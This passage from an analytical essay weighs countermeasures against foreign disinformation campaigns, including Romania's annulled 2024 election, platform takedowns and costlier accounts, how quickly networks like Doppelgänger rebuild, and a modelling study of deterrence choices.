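Annulling an election takes the gain away at once from everyone who benefited from the result. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23%. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no spending. Intelligence files that the president then declassified described a coordinated network of accounts and undeclared payments to influencers. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the runoff, when some Romanians abroad had already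 started voting.

Annulling an election should discourage anyone who wants to install a particular president, but it may encourage an operator who would be equally satisfied with chaos. A state that wants Romanians to distrust their institutions arguably gains more from a cancelled election than from its candidate's narrow defeat.

The Romanian court also had to decide quickly. It ruled less than two weeks after the first round, while tracing Kramer's robocall took almost three. Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberals, a governing party, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. If so, at least part of what looked like a foreign operation had a domestic sponsor. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, later warned against annulling elections solely on the basis of classified intelligence.

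It is also unclear whether the operation changed the outcome. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, so the operation decided who reached the runoff only if it supplied at least that many votes. Nobody has shown that it did, and the studies of AI persuasion suggest that persuading so many people would be hard. But a court that required proof of the effect on votes would almost never annul an election.

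More than nine million people voted in the annulled election, most of them not for Georgescu. The authorities barred him from the May 2025 rerun, which Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won with about 54% of the vote against the nationalist George Simion. The annulment therefore didn't end support for nationalists, and it gave many of their voters a new reason to believe the system was against them.

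Whether annulling an election is worth the risk depends mostly on who decides. A government that can cancel an election on secret evidence of foreign interference can use that power to stay in office after losing, and such interference is easy to find if cheap AI accounts praise every candidate. An independent court that publishes its evidence and orders a quick rerun makes abuse less likely, but voters still lose the election they took part in. Annulment makes most sense for serious fraud that probably decided the result. It does far too much harm to be an everyday deterrent, because the penalty falls on voters and a foreign operator can trigger it at little expense.

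### Deterrence by denial

Deterrence by denial discourages an operation by making it less likely to succeed. Platforms can remove fake accounts, verify advertisers and make accounts more expensive, and journalists can expose an operation before its stories spread. None of this requires knowing who the operator is. For example, X can suspend a thousand accounts that post identical material without knowing whether their owner is in Moscow.

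In the running model, these measures either raise c, the cost per message, or lower the value of the messages. The table starts from cheap AI (c = 2) with no penalty. The last column gives the fine that would still be needed at p = 0.1.

| Measure | Messages sent | Messages people can see | Net gain | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | $5m | above $50m |
| Cost per message doubles to $4 | 625,000 | 625,000 | $2.5m | above $25m |
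| Each message is worth 30% less | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | $2.45m | above $24.5m |
| Platforms block three quarters of messages before anyone sees them | 625,000 | 156,000 | $1.25m | above $12.5m |
| Cost doubles and platforms block three quarters | 156,000 | 39,000 | $0.63m | above $6.3m |

Doubling the operator's costs lowers the fine needed to deter it by as much as doubling the chance of catching it. Blocking messages is especially effective because the operator also sends fewer when fewer get through. Unlike a flat fine, denial shrinks an operation that goes ahead anyway.

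Like a per-message fine, denial alone never stops the operator completely in this model. But real operations also have fixed costs, such as salaries and the upkeep of fake news sites. If those came to $1.5 million, the operator would lose money once platforms blocked three quarters of its messages.

#### Removing accounts and making them expensive

By 10 October 2026, X's suspensions had cut the visible Doppelgänger posts from roughly 150,000 to 38,000, also a reduction of about three quarters. But X removed the posts after they had appeared, so some people had presumably already seen them. The benefit is smaller than in the table and depends on how quickly X acted.

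The speed of removal also determines how much the price of an account adds to the cost of each post. On the Cambridge figures, a phone code costs $0.26 for a US number and $4.93 for a Japanese one. Each of Doppelgänger's 1,000 accounts posted about 150 times, so even a Japanese code would have added only about 3 cents per post. If X had closed each account after a single post, the code would have added the full $4.93, raising c from $2 to about $6.93 and cutting the operator's net gain from $5 million to $1.4 million. With US codes, the same fast removal would have added only 26 cents per post, so platforms need both fast removal and expensive accounts.

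New accounts are easy to make in bulk. Alethea found that the operators had created every spreading account it sampled within the same 8.5 hours on 5 October, two days before the campaign started. A platform could restrict accounts for their first month. But the main personas were already a month old, and an operator that keeps websites in reserve for 17 months can wait. Waiting periods probably hinder small operators more than they hinder state contractors.

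Verifying advertisers raises the cost of buying reach, because an operator has to present a real person or company. The operator can hire one, as criminals hire people to open bank accounts, but that costs money and creates a witness.

Denial can also harm lawful users. Suppose a platform has 100 million real accounts and 100,000 fake ones, and its detection system catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags one real account in a thousand. It would suspend 90,000 fake accounts and 100,000 real accounts. Identity checks would prevent some of those mistakes, but they would endanger people who need to stay anonymous, including the Chinese dissidents whom state-linked networks harass. A government that can order platforms to remove "inauthentic" accounts may be tempted to order its critics' accounts removed too.

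#### What exposure does to a contractor

Exposing a false story quickly makes it less useful to its operators if people hear that it is false before they believe it, or if newspapers don't repeat it. EU DisinfoLab concluded that defenders had managed to "wound but not kill" Doppelgänger. It added that researchers spend staff time and legal fees on each exposure and can be put in danger by it, while the operators seemed to have ample funds.

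Contractors may even benefit from exposure. Lyndell found that the SDA's staff had collected reposts of the yacht story, and efforts to debunk it, in a folder for the presidential administration. The SDA's client pays for apparent influence, and a Western fact-check suggests that a story drew attention. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions* warns that the 4.1 million views it counted on Doppelgänger posts may be inflated, possibly because the SDA used bots to meet its targets.

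An operation that persuades nobody may still be profitable for the contractor running it, as long as the client can't tell. Reports exposing an operation should therefore state its actual reach as well as its false claims. A report that 1,000 bots mostly interacted with each other is less useful to the contractor than one that calls the operation a major threat to democracy.

### How fast networks rebuild

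| Target | What replaced it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| RT's main website, after the EU ban in early March 2022 | A mirror site that people in the EU could still open in April 2026 | Days |
| Doppelgänger domains, after the September 2024 seizure | New domains, some with the same name and a different ending | Weeks |
| Doppelgänger's posts on X, which nearly stopped one November | Over 200 posts in a day, then an average of 62 a day | About two weeks |
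| The news sites Euromore and Golos, after British sanctions in December 2025 | Euroview and Govorit | Under five months |

The RT entry comes from DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) and the domain entry from DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026). It isn't clear why the posts on X paused. The table over-represents networks that came back, because researchers rarely report on networks that disappeared for good.

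Operators can replace a seized domain quickly. DomainTools found that when the US government seized rrn.media, the operators moved to rrn.so. The British sanctions achieved more. Euromore and Golos stopped publishing regularly, and their successors had to start again with new names and probably much smaller audiences. Five months of lower output is a real setback for an operator, especially if an election falls within that period.

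Some parts of a network are harder to replace than others. In the October 2026 campaign, links from more than 1,000 accounts ran through 16 disposable domains to one cloaking page and one redirect server, which sent readers to three fake news sites. Shutting down the server would have broken every link at once, while suspending half the accounts would have left the rest working.

Operators whom fines do not reach also depend on suppliers that governments can penalize. The 48 Doppelgänger domains in the DomainTools study used American registrars and hosting services, including Cloudflare and Google Cloud, and their servers were not concentrated in Russia. Western governments can regulate those companies, which have reputations and assets to protect. Britain has also sanctioned the hosting company AEZA for providing services to the SDA's campaigns. If suppliers shared information about repeat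 customers, an operator dropped by one would find it harder to get the same service from another. Suppliers would also need to let wrongly blocked customers appeal.

### Choosing between countermeasures

Governments have limited money, so they have to choose between punishment and denial. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) models that choice formally using influence diagrams, which are charts of decisions, uncertain events and payoffs, with arrows showing which affects which. The defender picks a measure, which affects both the chance that the adversary attacks and how much damage an attack does. The defender's expected loss is the cost of the measure plus the chance of an attack multiplied by the expected damage.

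Vonk and colleagues simulated a cyberattack on critical infrastructure such as power grids, not an influence operation. They compared five measures with doing nothing, in 1,000 variants of the scenario. They took the costs, damage and probabilities from a literature review, and seven junior analysts then adjusted them. Each run drew its inputs at random from the resulting ranges.

In the first version, the adversary attacks with a fixed probability after each measure. Market restrictions, such as banning a hostile country's equipment, ranked best most often. Measures that relied on threats varied most, ranking among the best in some runs and among the worst in others. A failed threat leaves the defender exposed, whereas a measure such as better resilience still limits the damage if an attack comes.

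The first ranking is hard to reproduce from the inputs in the paper's appendix. At the average values, sharing intelligence with allies costs $150 million. An attack follows half the time and does about $200 million of damage, so the total expected loss is about $250 million. Market restrictions cost $400 million before any attack, so they should usually look worse.

In the second version, the adversary also calculates. The defender works out whether the adversary would attack after each measure, then picks the cheapest measure that prevents an attack or, if none does, the one that most limits the loss.

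| Defender's choice | Runs out of 1,000 | Runs in which the adversary still attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Share intelligence with allies | 712 | 15 |
| Restrict the market | 110 | 0 |
| Improve resilience across society | 99 | 1 |
| Use offensive cyber operations | 79 | 3 |
| Announce threats publicly | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The adversary attacked in only 19 runs, but these measures wouldn't necessarily stop 98% of real attacks, because the second version assumes that the defender knows exactly how the adversary weighs gains and losses. Governments don't know this about the Kremlin.

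Both versions of the model use assumed probabilities, not measured ones. For all five measures, and for doing nothing, the assumed chance of deterring the adversary was one of the two inputs that affected the result most. Vonk and colleagues call their experiments "semi-synthetic" and present the model as a prototype. It can show which measures still help when a threat fails, but not how often threats fail.

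Applying the method to influence operations would require the same missing numbers. Platforms could record how long a network takes to return after a takedown, what its replacement accounts cost, and how many real people see its posts before removal. Measuring whether sanctions on 24 employees made someone else turn down the job would be much harder.
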